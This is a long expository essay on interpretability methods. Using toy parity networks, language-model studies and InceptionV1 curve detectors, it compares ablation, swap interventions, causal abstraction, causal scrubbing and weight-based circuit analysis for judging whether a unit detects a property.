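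Zero ablation can also put a network into a state that no input produces. On the eleven strings with two or more ones, it leaves h₁ off while h₂ is on, as if a string had at least two ones but not at least one. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) distinguishes between two harms of ablation, the loss of the information the unit supplied and the noise that the unfamiliar value adds to everything that follows. Only the loss of information supports a claim about the unit's function.

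The average is not always a safe replacement either, since an on-off unit never takes the value 15/16. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a fourth method, which uses the constant that does the least damage. In the count network the average is already such a constant, because no constant leaves more than 15, 12, 12 and 15 strings correct for h₁ to h₄ respectively. For p in the single-carrier network, every constant leaves 8 correct.

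In large models, how much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that zero, mean and resampled ablation agreed to within seven points when they replaced the parts that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction. When the reverse experiment kept those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros but in only 3 per cent with resampled values. Pochinkov and colleagues removed a random half of the attention neurons from the language model Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60 per cent to 50 with averages and 48 with zeros, but to between 18 and 27 when the replacement values came from random or generated text.

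A fall to chance under all three methods doesn't show that a unit carries the parity of the whole string. A network could compute the XOR of the first two bits in a unit x and the XOR of the last two in a unit y, then combine x and y with the small XOR network that Rumelhart and colleagues described. If x is replaced with 0, with its average of 0.5, or with its value on another string, the network gets exactly 8 of the 16 strings right. It fails as completely as the single-carrier network does without p, even though x depends only on the first two bits.

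Supporters of the removal requirement can exclude both h₁ and x by requiring both that the unit track parity and that the network fail without it. Among the four test networks, only p in the single-carrier network passes this combined test. Each of the two copies in the duplicate network fails it, because removing one copy changes nothing.

### Single units that trained networks need

The best-known positive result in a language model concerns subject-verb agreement. An English verb must agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the boys near the car greet". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent network with 1,300 hidden units trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb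 form a higher probability than the wrong one.

Only two units, when removed, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the hard sentences, in which the subject and the intervening noun differ in number. One mattered for plural subjects and the other for singular ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the loss was under ten points.

| Example sentence | Intact | Plural unit at zero | Singular unit at zero |
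|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

The pattern of losses is more informative than any single figure. General damage to the network would probably have affected short sentences too, but these were unharmed. Lakretz and colleagues also trained a classifier on the rest of the network, which could still read the subject's number for several words after the subject. That signal became unreliable when a second noun arrived, while the signal in the two number units remained reliable. The first unit is therefore better described as storing a plural subject's number across intervening nouns than as detecting plurals. Establishing this required both the sentences on which the network failed and those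 it still handled correctly.

The finding that ablation spares sentences with plural subjects deserves some caution. Lakretz and colleagues say the singular unit stores a value only when the subject is singular. If so, its ordinary value on plural subjects would be close to zero, and zero ablation would spare those sentences whatever the unit did for the network. Likewise, setting p to zero in the single-carrier network produces errors only on odd strings, because p is already zero on even ones.

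Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, repeated the approach on French gender. They trained eight networks of the same size from different random starting weights and removed units one at a time. They report between one and five critical units per network, although their table lists no more than three for any network. In some sentences where a noun of the other gender intervened, removing one of these units lowered accuracy by more than 40 per cent. Accuracy fell much more for agreement with feminine nouns than with masculine nouns, which they take as a sign that the networks treat masculine as a default and store it more diffusely.

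Their graphs highlight any unit whose removal lowers accuracy by more than three standard deviations. If the effects of 1,300 irrelevant units followed a normal distribution, one or two would exceed that threshold by chance, and the number would grow with each additional type of sentence tested. The size of the largest losses, and the fact that every network had at least one such unit, are better evidence than the threshold.

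### Two cells on one Sudoku board

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, report a more tightly controlled case. They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out one placement at a time. A cell is a *naked single* when the digits already in its row, column and box rule out all but one candidate. In the network's last layer, they found 91 neurons whose average activation was much higher when a particular cell was a naked single than when it had any other number of candidates. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and ten had two.

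They then collected 1,000 boards on which two cells were naked singles at the same time. On each board they took the cell that the network was about to fill, the target cell, and set the neuron or neurons for it to their average values. The network gives every possible placement a score, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit for the correct digit in the target cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit for the correct digit in the other cell rose by 0.66.

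A drop in overall accuracy would have been much weaker evidence. It could have come from noise that the replacement value spread through the last layer, or from damage to something that every placement needs. The two-cell design makes both explanations unlikely, because both logits come from the same board and the same run of the network, so general damage should have lowered both. Logits are also better evidence here than probabilities, which must add up to one, so a loss for one cell tends to raise the other. Nothing forces one logit to remain steady when another falls.

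The control shows which cell the neuron affects, but not what the neuron does for that cell. Before the last layer, the correct digit already led the other eight digits for its cell in 98.77 per cent of cases. The neuron's outgoing weights raise all nine digits for that cell by almost the same amount. The neuron therefore leads the network to fill the cell now, while earlier layers have worked out the digit. A researcher who saw only the fall of 11.4 might have concluded that the neuron chooses the digit.

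### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the reasoning behind removal experiments on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They removed the simulation's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

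Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. By the removal criterion, these would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call that reading "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specific to a game. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding bits, and removing it stops any game that depends on that operation.

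The example is related to parity because a circuit that adds three bits produces a sum bit and a carry bit, and the sum bit is the parity of the three. Some of the transistors that seemed to belong to a game may have been parts of a parity circuit, and the game test could not have shown this. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had made a similar objection with an imaginary researcher who studies computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with no picture all have a damaged video card, so she learns that the card is necessary but not how it works.

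Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. That would help, since three whole games are a coarse measure of what a transistor does. But the count network only determines parity, and zero ablation still picks out h₁. Even a test behaviour that involves only one function can depend on many parts that each contribute a piece of it, and all of these parts are necessary in the same sense.

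### How much an ablation removes

Removal experiments usually treat a unit as either present or gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the usual methods in fact remove different amounts of a unit's signal on different inputs, and that the amount is an accident of the data. They pair each input with a partner that has the opposite answer. Let a be the unit's activation on the input and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Fixing the unit at a value v then gives a dose of

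λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where its value indicates neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to its partner's value.

In the single-carrier network, p is 1 on an odd string and 0 on its even partner, so m = 0.5 and Δ = −1, and zero ablation gives λ = −1. On an even string Δ = +1, and zero ablation gives λ = 1. Setting p to zero reverses its signal on half of the strings and does nothing on the other half. Mean ablation gives λ = 0 on all sixteen strings, and resampling gives either 1 or −1 at random. For h₁, λ is usually undefined, because h₁ has the same value on both strings unless one of them is 0000, which makes Δ zero for the other pairs.

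Ahmad and colleagues tested whether four language models with seven to nine billion parameters could judge simple factual statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons with an unusually large influence. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 53 to 57 per cent. Ablation changed the neurons by different amounts on different pairs. When averages were used as the replacement, the change on some pairs was as much as 5.1 times that of a full swap, because the neuron's values on the two statements were very close.

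Ahmad and colleagues also offer an explanation of *self-repair*, the common finding that a network loses less than expected when a component is removed, as if other components had taken over. Suppose a unit raises the right answer's score by 10, and a later unit responds by lowering it by 4. Removing the first unit removes both effects, so the score falls by 6. A researcher who expected a fall of 10 might conclude that another component had compensated, although the later unit has only stopped lowering the score. Ahmad and colleagues call units like the later one *counterweights*.

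To test this explanation, they varied the dose to the core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. If a component switches on when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight's contribution should instead change steadily along a line,

E = own + γλ,

where γ, the slope, is negative for a counterweight and "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the line fitted to one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, averaged over true and false statements, the contribution is about −0.9 with the core intact, −0.2 with the core at the midpoint and +0.5 with the core reversed. GPT-2 Small gave a similar result on a task where the model has to supply the correct one of two names. Seven of the ten later attention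 heads (components that move information between words) followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had described most of these as backups.

The evidence that these responses are gradual is stronger than the evidence that they are linear. Fitted lines predicted the responses at intermediate doses reasonably well, but interpolating linearly between neighbouring measurements predicted them better. The responses levelled off beyond a full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on only after damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for compensating components of either kind by removing an important set of components and then finding which others have become more important to the output.

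The drop in performance after a unit is removed is a poor measure of how much the unit contributes. The drop may be large because the intervention was far stronger than the researcher intended, or small because another part of the network partly cancels the unit's strong influence. When removal has no effect, as in the bystander network, the result is easier to interpret if the researcher knows that the unit has no path to the output.

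### Controls that make removal more informative

Supporters of ablation can accept most of these objections and ask for better experiments. One option is to add a *selective control*, which checks that removing the unit does not impair something it should leave unaffected. The second Sudoku cell is an example. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three attention heads in this way, each suppressing illegal placements in one region of the board. Ablating each head raised the logits of illegal placements in its own region by between 0.94 and 1.69 and slightly lowered them in a comparable region elsewhere. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a selective control to groups of neurons associated with different kinds of task. In a model with 32 billion parameters, removing a task's own neurons always hurt performance on that task more than removing another task's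 neurons, whether the replacement was zero, the average or the value from a contrasting input.

A selective control can rule out a rival explanation only if the control behaviour depends on what the unit would carry under that explanation. Suppose the single-carrier network had a second output, copied from h₃, that reports whether at least three bits are on. Setting either p or h₁ to zero would ruin the parity answer and leave the second output intact, so this control could not distinguish the two units. A second output copied from h₁, reporting whether any bit is on, would distinguish them. It would stay correct on all sixteen strings with p set to zero, but only on 0000 with h₁ set to zero.

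*Graded ablation* reduces the unit's signal in steps, which shows whether the network degrades steadily or collapses at one point. It also avoids relying on a single reduction of unknown size. In the test networks, however, the final answers don't show the gradual change. When either h₁ or p is multiplied by 0.6, all sixteen answers stay correct (taking the output's cut-off for p as 0.5), but when it is multiplied by 0.5, only eight do. The totals that reach the output are more informative. Reducing h₁ lowers the total on fifteen strings, seven of them even, whereas reducing p lowers it only on the eight odd strings. The activation profile has already shown this difference in a network this simple, but the totals could reveal something new in a deeper network, where later units may amplify or oppose the change.

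Comparison with *matched random units* tests whether removing almost anything would have done the same harm. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed important for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of these heads cut the score by 40.6 points and mean ablation cut it by 36.3, while removing five random heads cut it by about 6. Lakretz and colleagues went further and tested every unit, so each of the two number units could be compared with 1,299 others.

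Random units make a fair comparison only if they resemble the candidate in how active they are and how strongly they connect to later units. Otherwise a highly active unit may stand out only because most of the others are less active. The replacement value also has to suit the comparison. In the single-carrier network, zero ablation leaves 8 correct answers for both p and h₁, so p doesn't stand out. Mean ablation leaves 8 for p and at least 12 for every count unit.

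## The view that the network must use the unit's value as parity

Zero ablation could not distinguish h₁ in the count network from p in the single-carrier network, because it measures how much a network depends on a unit, not how the units that receive its value use it. A stricter view of parity detectors also requires that when a researcher sets the unit to the value it has on an odd string, the rest of the network responds as it would to an odd string.

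*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the general position behind this view, that explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it, which includes knowing what would have happened if things had been different. On that account, calling the unit a parity detector explains the network's answer only if the answer would have been different had the unit held the value for the other parity. A swap intervention tests this directly.

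### Swapping values in the test networks

In a swap, the *donor* is the string that supplies the unit's value, and the *receiver* is the string the network then runs on. If the network uses the unit's value as parity, it should output the donor's parity.

Suppose the receiver is 0110, which is even, and the donor is 0111, which is odd. In the single-carrier network, the swap changes p from 0 to 1 and the output from "even" to "odd", as predicted. In the count network, h₁ is 1 on both strings, so the output stays "even" after the swap.

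The usual score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the output is what the hypothesis predicts. Here that is

score = (pairs on which the output equals the donor's parity) / (all pairs tested).

Sixteen strings make 256 ordered pairs, including each string paired with itself. The table gives the results of calculating all of them directly.

| Network | Unit swapped | All 256 pairs | 128 pairs with different parity | 128 pairs with the same parity |
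|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-carrier | p | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Count | h₁ or h₄ | 137 | 16 | 121 |
| Count | h₂ or h₃ | 161 | 56 | 105 |
| Bystander | p | 128 | 0 | 128 |

The figure for h₁ can be checked by counting. If the donor is 0000, the swap sets h₁ to 0 and the network outputs "even" for all 16 receivers, which matches the donor's parity each time. The other fifteen donors, eight odd and seven even, all set h₁ to 1. The network then outputs "odd" for nine receivers (the eight odd strings and 0000) and "even" for seven. Each odd donor therefore gives nine matches and each even donor gives seven, for a total of 121 (8 × 9 + 7 × 7). Adding the 16 from donor 0000 gives 137.

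A swap that has no effect still scores 128 out of 256, because half of the pairs have the same parity. The overall score of 63 per cent for h₂ may therefore sound better than it is. The pairs with different parity are more informative, since the output has to change on each of them. The output changes on all 128 of these pairs when p is swapped in the single-carrier network, but on only 16 when h₁ is swapped.

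Swaps also distinguish p from x, the unit for the XOR of the first two bits. Although x had passed all three kinds of ablation, swapping it gives the donor's parity on only 128 of the 256 pairs.

A failed label can lead to a better one. Suppose we hypothesize instead that x carries the parity of the first two bits and that the network combines it with the parity of the last two. The predicted output is then the parity of the donor's first two bits and the receiver's last two, which is correct on all 256 pairs. The score therefore depends on the whole hypothesis, including its claim about how the rest of the network uses the unit's value.

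### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a formal definition of when such a hypothesis is true of a network. It treats both the hypothesis and the network as *causal models*, sets of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others. The hypothesis about p is a small model in which four bits determine a variable P, which is "odd" or "even", and P determines the answer. The network is a larger model with one variable for each unit.

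The researcher matches each variable in the small model with one or more units and specifies which activations correspond to which values. The small model is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on the matched units has the same result as the corresponding intervention on the small model. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L_i is the network under intervention i, H is the small model, τ translates states of the network into states of the small model, and ω translates interventions. The small model may leave out units that have no counterpart in it, as it leaves out h₁ to h₄ here.

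When p is matched to P, the single-carrier network satisfies the definition. The bystander network does not, because changing P changes the small model's answer, but changing p does not change the network's answer. *Causal Abstraction* argues that interpretability research needs a precise framework of this kind to avoid "just-so" stories with no connection to a network's internal workings.

The main example in Geiger and colleagues' paper is closely related to parity. In the *hierarchical equality* task, a person or network sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If the objects are single bits, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. In 0110, for instance, neither pair matches, so the answer is "yes". Networks trained on a version of the task with richer objects did not fit the obvious three-step algorithm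 when researchers matched its variables with sets of neurons. They fit it only after researchers rotated the layer's activations, so the causal abstraction school does not expect a trained network to keep each variable in its own unit.

### Replacing everything the hypothesis permits

Researchers can use a swap to test whether the output changes when it should, and *causal scrubbing* to test whether it stays the same when it should. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as a more systematic form of ablation, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

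In this method, the researcher replaces activations with their values on other inputs. If the hypothesis gives an activation a meaning, the other input must be one for which the meaning is the same; if it treats the activation as unimportant, any input will do. The researcher makes as many of these replacements as possible at once, then measures how well the network still performs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not suffer.

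Take the hypothesis that one unit carries parity and that nothing else matters to the output.

- In the single-carrier network, replacing p with its value on another string of the same parity changes nothing, and all 16 answers stay correct.
- In the bystander network, the hypothesis also permits replacing what the count units send directly to the output. With values from a random string, the network gets 8 answers right on average.
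- In the count network, suppose the hypothesis is about h₁. Taking h₁ from a random string of the same parity, and the other three count units together from any random string, leaves an average of 8.6 correct.

Replacing h₁ alone would have left 15.1 of the sixteen strings correct, because h₁ has the same value on fifteen of them. Most of the errors therefore come from the replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis is true.

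A hypothesis that permits fewer replacements passes causal scrubbing more easily. For example, if p were claimed to carry the exact number of bits that are on, only strings with the same count could exchange values. The single-carrier network would still answer all 16 strings correctly, even though p has the same value whether one bit or three are on. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis can pass the test.

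In one public challenge, entrants received a small network that sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, and had to work out the secret rule behind the labels. The winning entry said that the rule compared each image with a particular picture of a "1", and the challenge's author, who knew the rule, confirmed this. Images that strongly resembled either the picture or its negative belonged to one class, and the images in between belonged to the other. As with parity, the correct class changes and then changes back as the resemblance score rises.

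The solvers sorted the 200 neurons in one layer into 48 that detected the "1", 31 that detected its negative and 121 that did nothing. Zero ablation was misleading here too, because the second group's resting value was below zero, so setting those neurons to zero pushed almost every image into the same class. When the solvers instead set each ablated neuron to its lowest observed value, removing either group reduced performance to chance on the images it was supposed to detect and barely affected it on images that resembled the other template.

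They then scrubbed all 200 neurons at once. They replaced each unused neuron's value with its value on any image, each inactive detector's with its value on any image where it should be inactive, and each active detector's with its value on an image with nearly the same resemblance score. The network kept 93 to 94 per cent of its original labels when the scores differed by at most about 1 per cent. This is strong evidence for the three groups, but weaker evidence for the label on any one neuron, since a few mistakes among 200 might change very few answers. The 6 to 7 per cent of the network's labels that changed also show that the account is incomplete.

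### Attention heads whose values did not transfer

Researchers often assign a role to a component after showing that ablating it harms the network's performance, that the relevant information can be decoded from its activation, and that restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether components that pass these three tests also pass a swap. The components were attention heads in three language models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) with seven to eight billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, dates, clock times and properties of numbers, including whether a number was odd or even.

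Quirke first set heads to zero to find small groups whose removal hurt performance on one kind of prompt more than on the others. This worked cleanly in 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type, including a control set of factual questions. Simple classifiers then identified the prompt type from these groups' activations with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. To test for repair, Quirke ablated a head and restored its original activation only on the prompt or only on the answer.

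The last step moved a head's activation from a donor prompt into a matched receiver prompt that required a different operation. If the activation carried the operation, the model's output on the receiver prompt should have shifted towards the answer that the donor's operation would give. Controls used donors with the same operation as the receiver, or with the same answer but a different operation.

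One head in Qwen looked promising on questions about clock times. Removing its group of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the head on the words of the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer by 1.209, but the increase was 1.338 in the control, where both prompts required the same operation. The swap apparently transferred something general about the donor prompt, which would have looked like a transfer of addition without the control.

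In Llama, restoring one head on the prompts about properties of numbers repaired all the damage from removing it, but its activation moved the donor's answer by only 0.001. Quirke's main comparison lists eight heads or groups of heads for which restoring the activation on the prompt repaired most of the damage, but none of them transferred the operation.

Despite these failures, the heads may still carry a transferable value, because the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Quirke also checked whether the general approach could detect a transferable state that was known to exist. In Qwen, injecting a known task direction raised success from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, one of three training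 runs produced a state that Quirke could use to override the operation. That intervention succeeded 94 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the best random control, but it did not act on attention heads.

An attention head produces many numbers for every word, so Quirke's results are weak evidence of how often a single unit would pass a swap. They do show that passing the three easier tests does not guarantee passing a swap. The controls matter for single units too. For parity, the equivalent control is a swap between strings of the same parity, which should leave the output unchanged. Swapping h₂ or h₃ fails this control on 23 of 128 pairs.

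### Three objections to swapping

One objection is that a swap, like zero ablation, can put the network into a state that no input produces. When the receiver is 0110 and the swap sets p to 1, the count units indicate that two bits are on, but p indicates that the number is odd. The same kind of conflict occurs in all 128 pairs with different parity, which are the pairs that provide the evidence. It is hard to avoid because p and the alternating sum s agree on every ordinary input, so the researcher has to make them disagree to find out which one the output follows.

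Supporters can reply that swapping at least gives the unit a value it really takes, whereas mean ablation sets h₁ to its average of 15/16. In the single-carrier network, p is also the output's only input, so a swap can't create an unfamiliar combination of inputs. In other networks it can. Suppose the output normally follows s, but two extra units take both p and s as inputs. One comes on only when p is 1 and s is 0, and adds 1 to the output's total. The other comes on only when p is 0 and s is 1, and subtracts 1. Swapping p now scores 256 out of 256, even though both extra units are off in normal runs on all sixteen strings and deleting them would change none of the network's answers.

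The objection therefore applies even when the hypothesis is about one fixed unit. A researcher can guard against it by checking whether the units through which p affects the output are ever active on ordinary inputs.

A second objection concerns swaps along a *direction*, a weighted combination of several units. Quirke cites Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) for the finding that such a swap can change a model's output through a dormant pathway that plays no part in the behaviour under study. This can happen in the bystander network if we add a unit r that is 0 on every string but has a connection of weight 2 to the output, then swap along the direction that combines p and r equally. When the donor and receiver differ in parity, the swap raises or lowers both p and r by 0.5. The change in r shifts the output's total by 1, which is exactly enough to reverse the answer.

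Swapping this direction scores 256 out of 256. Swapping p alone scores 128 because p, although it tracks parity, has no effect on the output. Swapping r alone also scores 128, because r could affect the output but never varies. The direction succeeds by combining the two units. A researcher who searches for the highest-scoring direction may well find this one.

The false positive can be disputed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues among the counterarguments to criticisms of this kind. A supporter of the method could also argue that a direction which reliably controls the answer is a real causal variable, even if the network does not normally use it. The direction would then be useful for controlling the network, but not for explaining its ordinary answers. This problem does not arise if researchers name p in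 their hypothesis in advance and swap only p, because the swap cannot change r.

The third objection is the most general. Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers may transform a layer's activations in any reversible way before making the swaps, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output. A perfect match found this way would not be evidence of how the network works.

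Geiger and colleagues give an example in which translation changes a variable's role. In one circuit, a variable D₁ records whether the first two bits are equal, while D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four bits and passes it to the output. D₁ has no effect on the output. But replacing D₂ with a new variable that records whether D₁ and D₂ agree gives a description of the same circuit in which the output depends on both D₁ and the new variable, so D₁ is an essential step. Setting one of the variables in this new description can require changing how D₂ works, which is a much larger intervention than holding a unit at a value.

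Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that the theorem has practical consequences. They trained small networks on hierarchical equality and compared three kinds of translation. Matching the algorithm with individual neurons generally scored lowest. Rotations did better but became less accurate in the third layer, and flexible non-linear translations scored almost perfectly in every layer. With the most flexible translations, even networks with random weights scored over 80 per cent. On a task that involves identifying the right name in a sentence, the score reached 100 per cent in language models with random weights, although these models could not do the task at all.

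Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that the network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, but not that each one is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do that. This answer is reasonable, but it means that judging an explanation requires evidence beyond the swap score.

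A claim about one fixed unit avoids the problem because the experiment uses the unit's own values, with no translation that a researcher could adjust until the score improves. The theorem also doesn't apply to the four test networks, because their count units lose information about which input bits are on. A researcher could still swap every unit in a layer and report the best one, but that is the ordinary problem of searching many candidates.

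### Harding's criteria for representation

Saying that the network uses the unit's value as parity is close to what philosophers mean when they say that the unit *represents* parity. Harding (2023) sets out conditions for such claims in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, and Geiger and colleagues summarise these conditions as three criteria.

- *Information.* The component's activity carries information about the property.
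- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible for the component to represent the property wrongly.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate why information is not enough. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a powerful enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. The bystander network's p is like the ripples, except that it is trivial to decode. It meets only the first criterion, while p in the single-carrier network meets both.

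The third criterion is harder to apply to a perfect detector. In the single-carrier network, p matches the parity of every string, so it can misrepresent parity only when a researcher intervenes. The swaps make it do so on 128 pairs, and each time the network gives the wrong answer for the string it received. Geiger and colleagues count errors produced by intervention as showing that misrepresentation is possible.

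A different difficulty arises when the unit is imperfect. Suppose a network's output depends only on q, the unit that matches parity on every string except 1111. The network calls 1111 "odd", and a natural explanation is that q misrepresents that string's parity. But if q is described as detecting whether a string contains one, three or four 1s, it makes no mistake. The swap score is higher for the second description, with 256 correct predictions out of 256 against 240 for parity. A researcher who always chose the label with the highest score could therefore never find a unit in error.

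Geiger and colleagues suggest that the less accurate description might still be the better explanation, either because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the deviation as an error and tends to correct it. If further training removed the mistake on 1111 by changing q, that would support calling q a faulty parity detector. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. The dispute matters little for a unit that gives the correct parity for all sixteen strings, but it affects almost any label for a unit in a trained language model.

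A unit that just copied p and passed the copy to the output would also meet all three criteria, and swapping it would score 256 out of 256, as for p. Only the connections into the two units distinguish the one that computes parity from the one that copies it.

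## The view that the weights must explain the response

Ablations and swaps can't distinguish unit p from a unit that only copies it. Circuit researchers, who explain networks by tracing the connections between units, conclude that measuring a unit's activity and effects is not enough. They think anyone who calls a unit a parity detector should be able to use the weights to show how it obtains parity from its inputs and what later units do with the result.

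We can also use weights to distinguish units that compute parity in different ways. Unit p adds the count units with alternating signs. A unit p′ could instead take its input from x (the XOR of the first two bits), y (the XOR of the last two) and z, which is on when both x and y are on. If p′ turns on when x + y − 2z exceeds 0.5, it has the same activation as p on all sixteen strings, and ablating or swapping it has the same effects. But deleting single connections affects the two units differently. By direct calculation, deleting p's connection from h₁, h₂, h₃ or h₄ in the single-carrier network leaves 8, 9, 12 or 15 correct answers respectively, while deleting any one of the three connections into p′ leaves 12.

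*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that claims about circuits are testable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change.

The outgoing weights matter as well. In the bystander network, the weight from p to the output is zero, so we know without any experiment that p has no effect. In the duplicate network, either copy can turn the output on, which explains why swapping one of them gives the donor's parity on only 192 of the 256 pairs.

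### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough attempt to meet this standard concerns ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The units respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues set out seven arguments that these units detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments on the units' responses, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network builds the units.

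| Evidence | What the researchers found | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Images optimised to activate a unit | They contain curves, even when the optimisation rewards variety | The unit responds to something that often accompanies curves |
| Photographs sorted by activation | Strong activations come from good curves, weaker ones from flat or rotated curves | The unit has a second function at ordinary activations |
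| Drawn curves and angles | The unit responds to curves of many radii and colours, and more weakly to lines and corners | The unit responds to colour, texture or any shape at the right angle |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, its neighbour's rises | The units detect unrelated things |
| Incoming weights | Earlier line and curve units excite the unit at points along the curve, and those with opposing orientations inhibit it | The response comes from some other computation |
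| Outgoing weights | Later units for circles, spirals and solid shapes take input from the curve units | Nothing later uses the units to detect curves |
| Weights written by hand | The rebuilt units respond much like the originals | The account of the weights omits something essential |

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the units were of clocks, so Cammarata and colleagues needed the weights to check whether it was a clock detector. Before the activation function, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a bias, so they could calculate exactly how much each earlier unit contributed by multiplying its activation by its weight. They then generated images from these contributions, which showed that the unit was responding to curves in the photographs. The same calculation for p on the string 0111 gives contributions of +1, −1, +1 and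 0 from the four count units.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. Strong activations almost always came from curves, but most activations are weak. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They attribute much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, because the contributions from earlier units revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This is plausible, but using the weights to correct the labels makes the labels less useful as an independent check. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the seven arguments do not rule out a rare second stimulus, and that the circuit contains many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

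The most unusual evidence is a hand-written circuit. The researchers set all the weights of a new network themselves, following their account of how lines and simpler curves combine into curves. On drawn curves of various radii and orientations, the artificial units' activations approximated those of the trained units. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes this to show that the researchers had divided the trained network into the right parts.

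Similar activations alone don't justify that conclusion. We could build a p′ that matches p on every string even though p works differently. A working reconstruction shows that the proposed algorithm can produce the response, but evidence that the network uses that algorithm has to come from the trained weights. The researchers who studied curve detectors had both kinds of evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar circuit in a different type of image network, where line detectors also combine into curve detectors.

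Later work has revised the description of what the ten units do together. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps between the orientations the units prefer, which they partly explained by other units that respond to curves in two orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in combinations of units, and these detectors filled most of the gaps. In *Structuring Sparsity*, which Cammarata co-wrote, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a single group of directions in the layer's activity that is active for curves at every orientation. They argue that each of the original units captures part of one continuous representation of orientation. The incoming weights still explain each unit's response, but "ten separate curve detectors" may be a poor description of what the layer represents.

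### What saliency should show for parity

Tracing weights is slow. Saliency is a shortcut that combines the effects of all the weights between an input and a unit into one number for each input.

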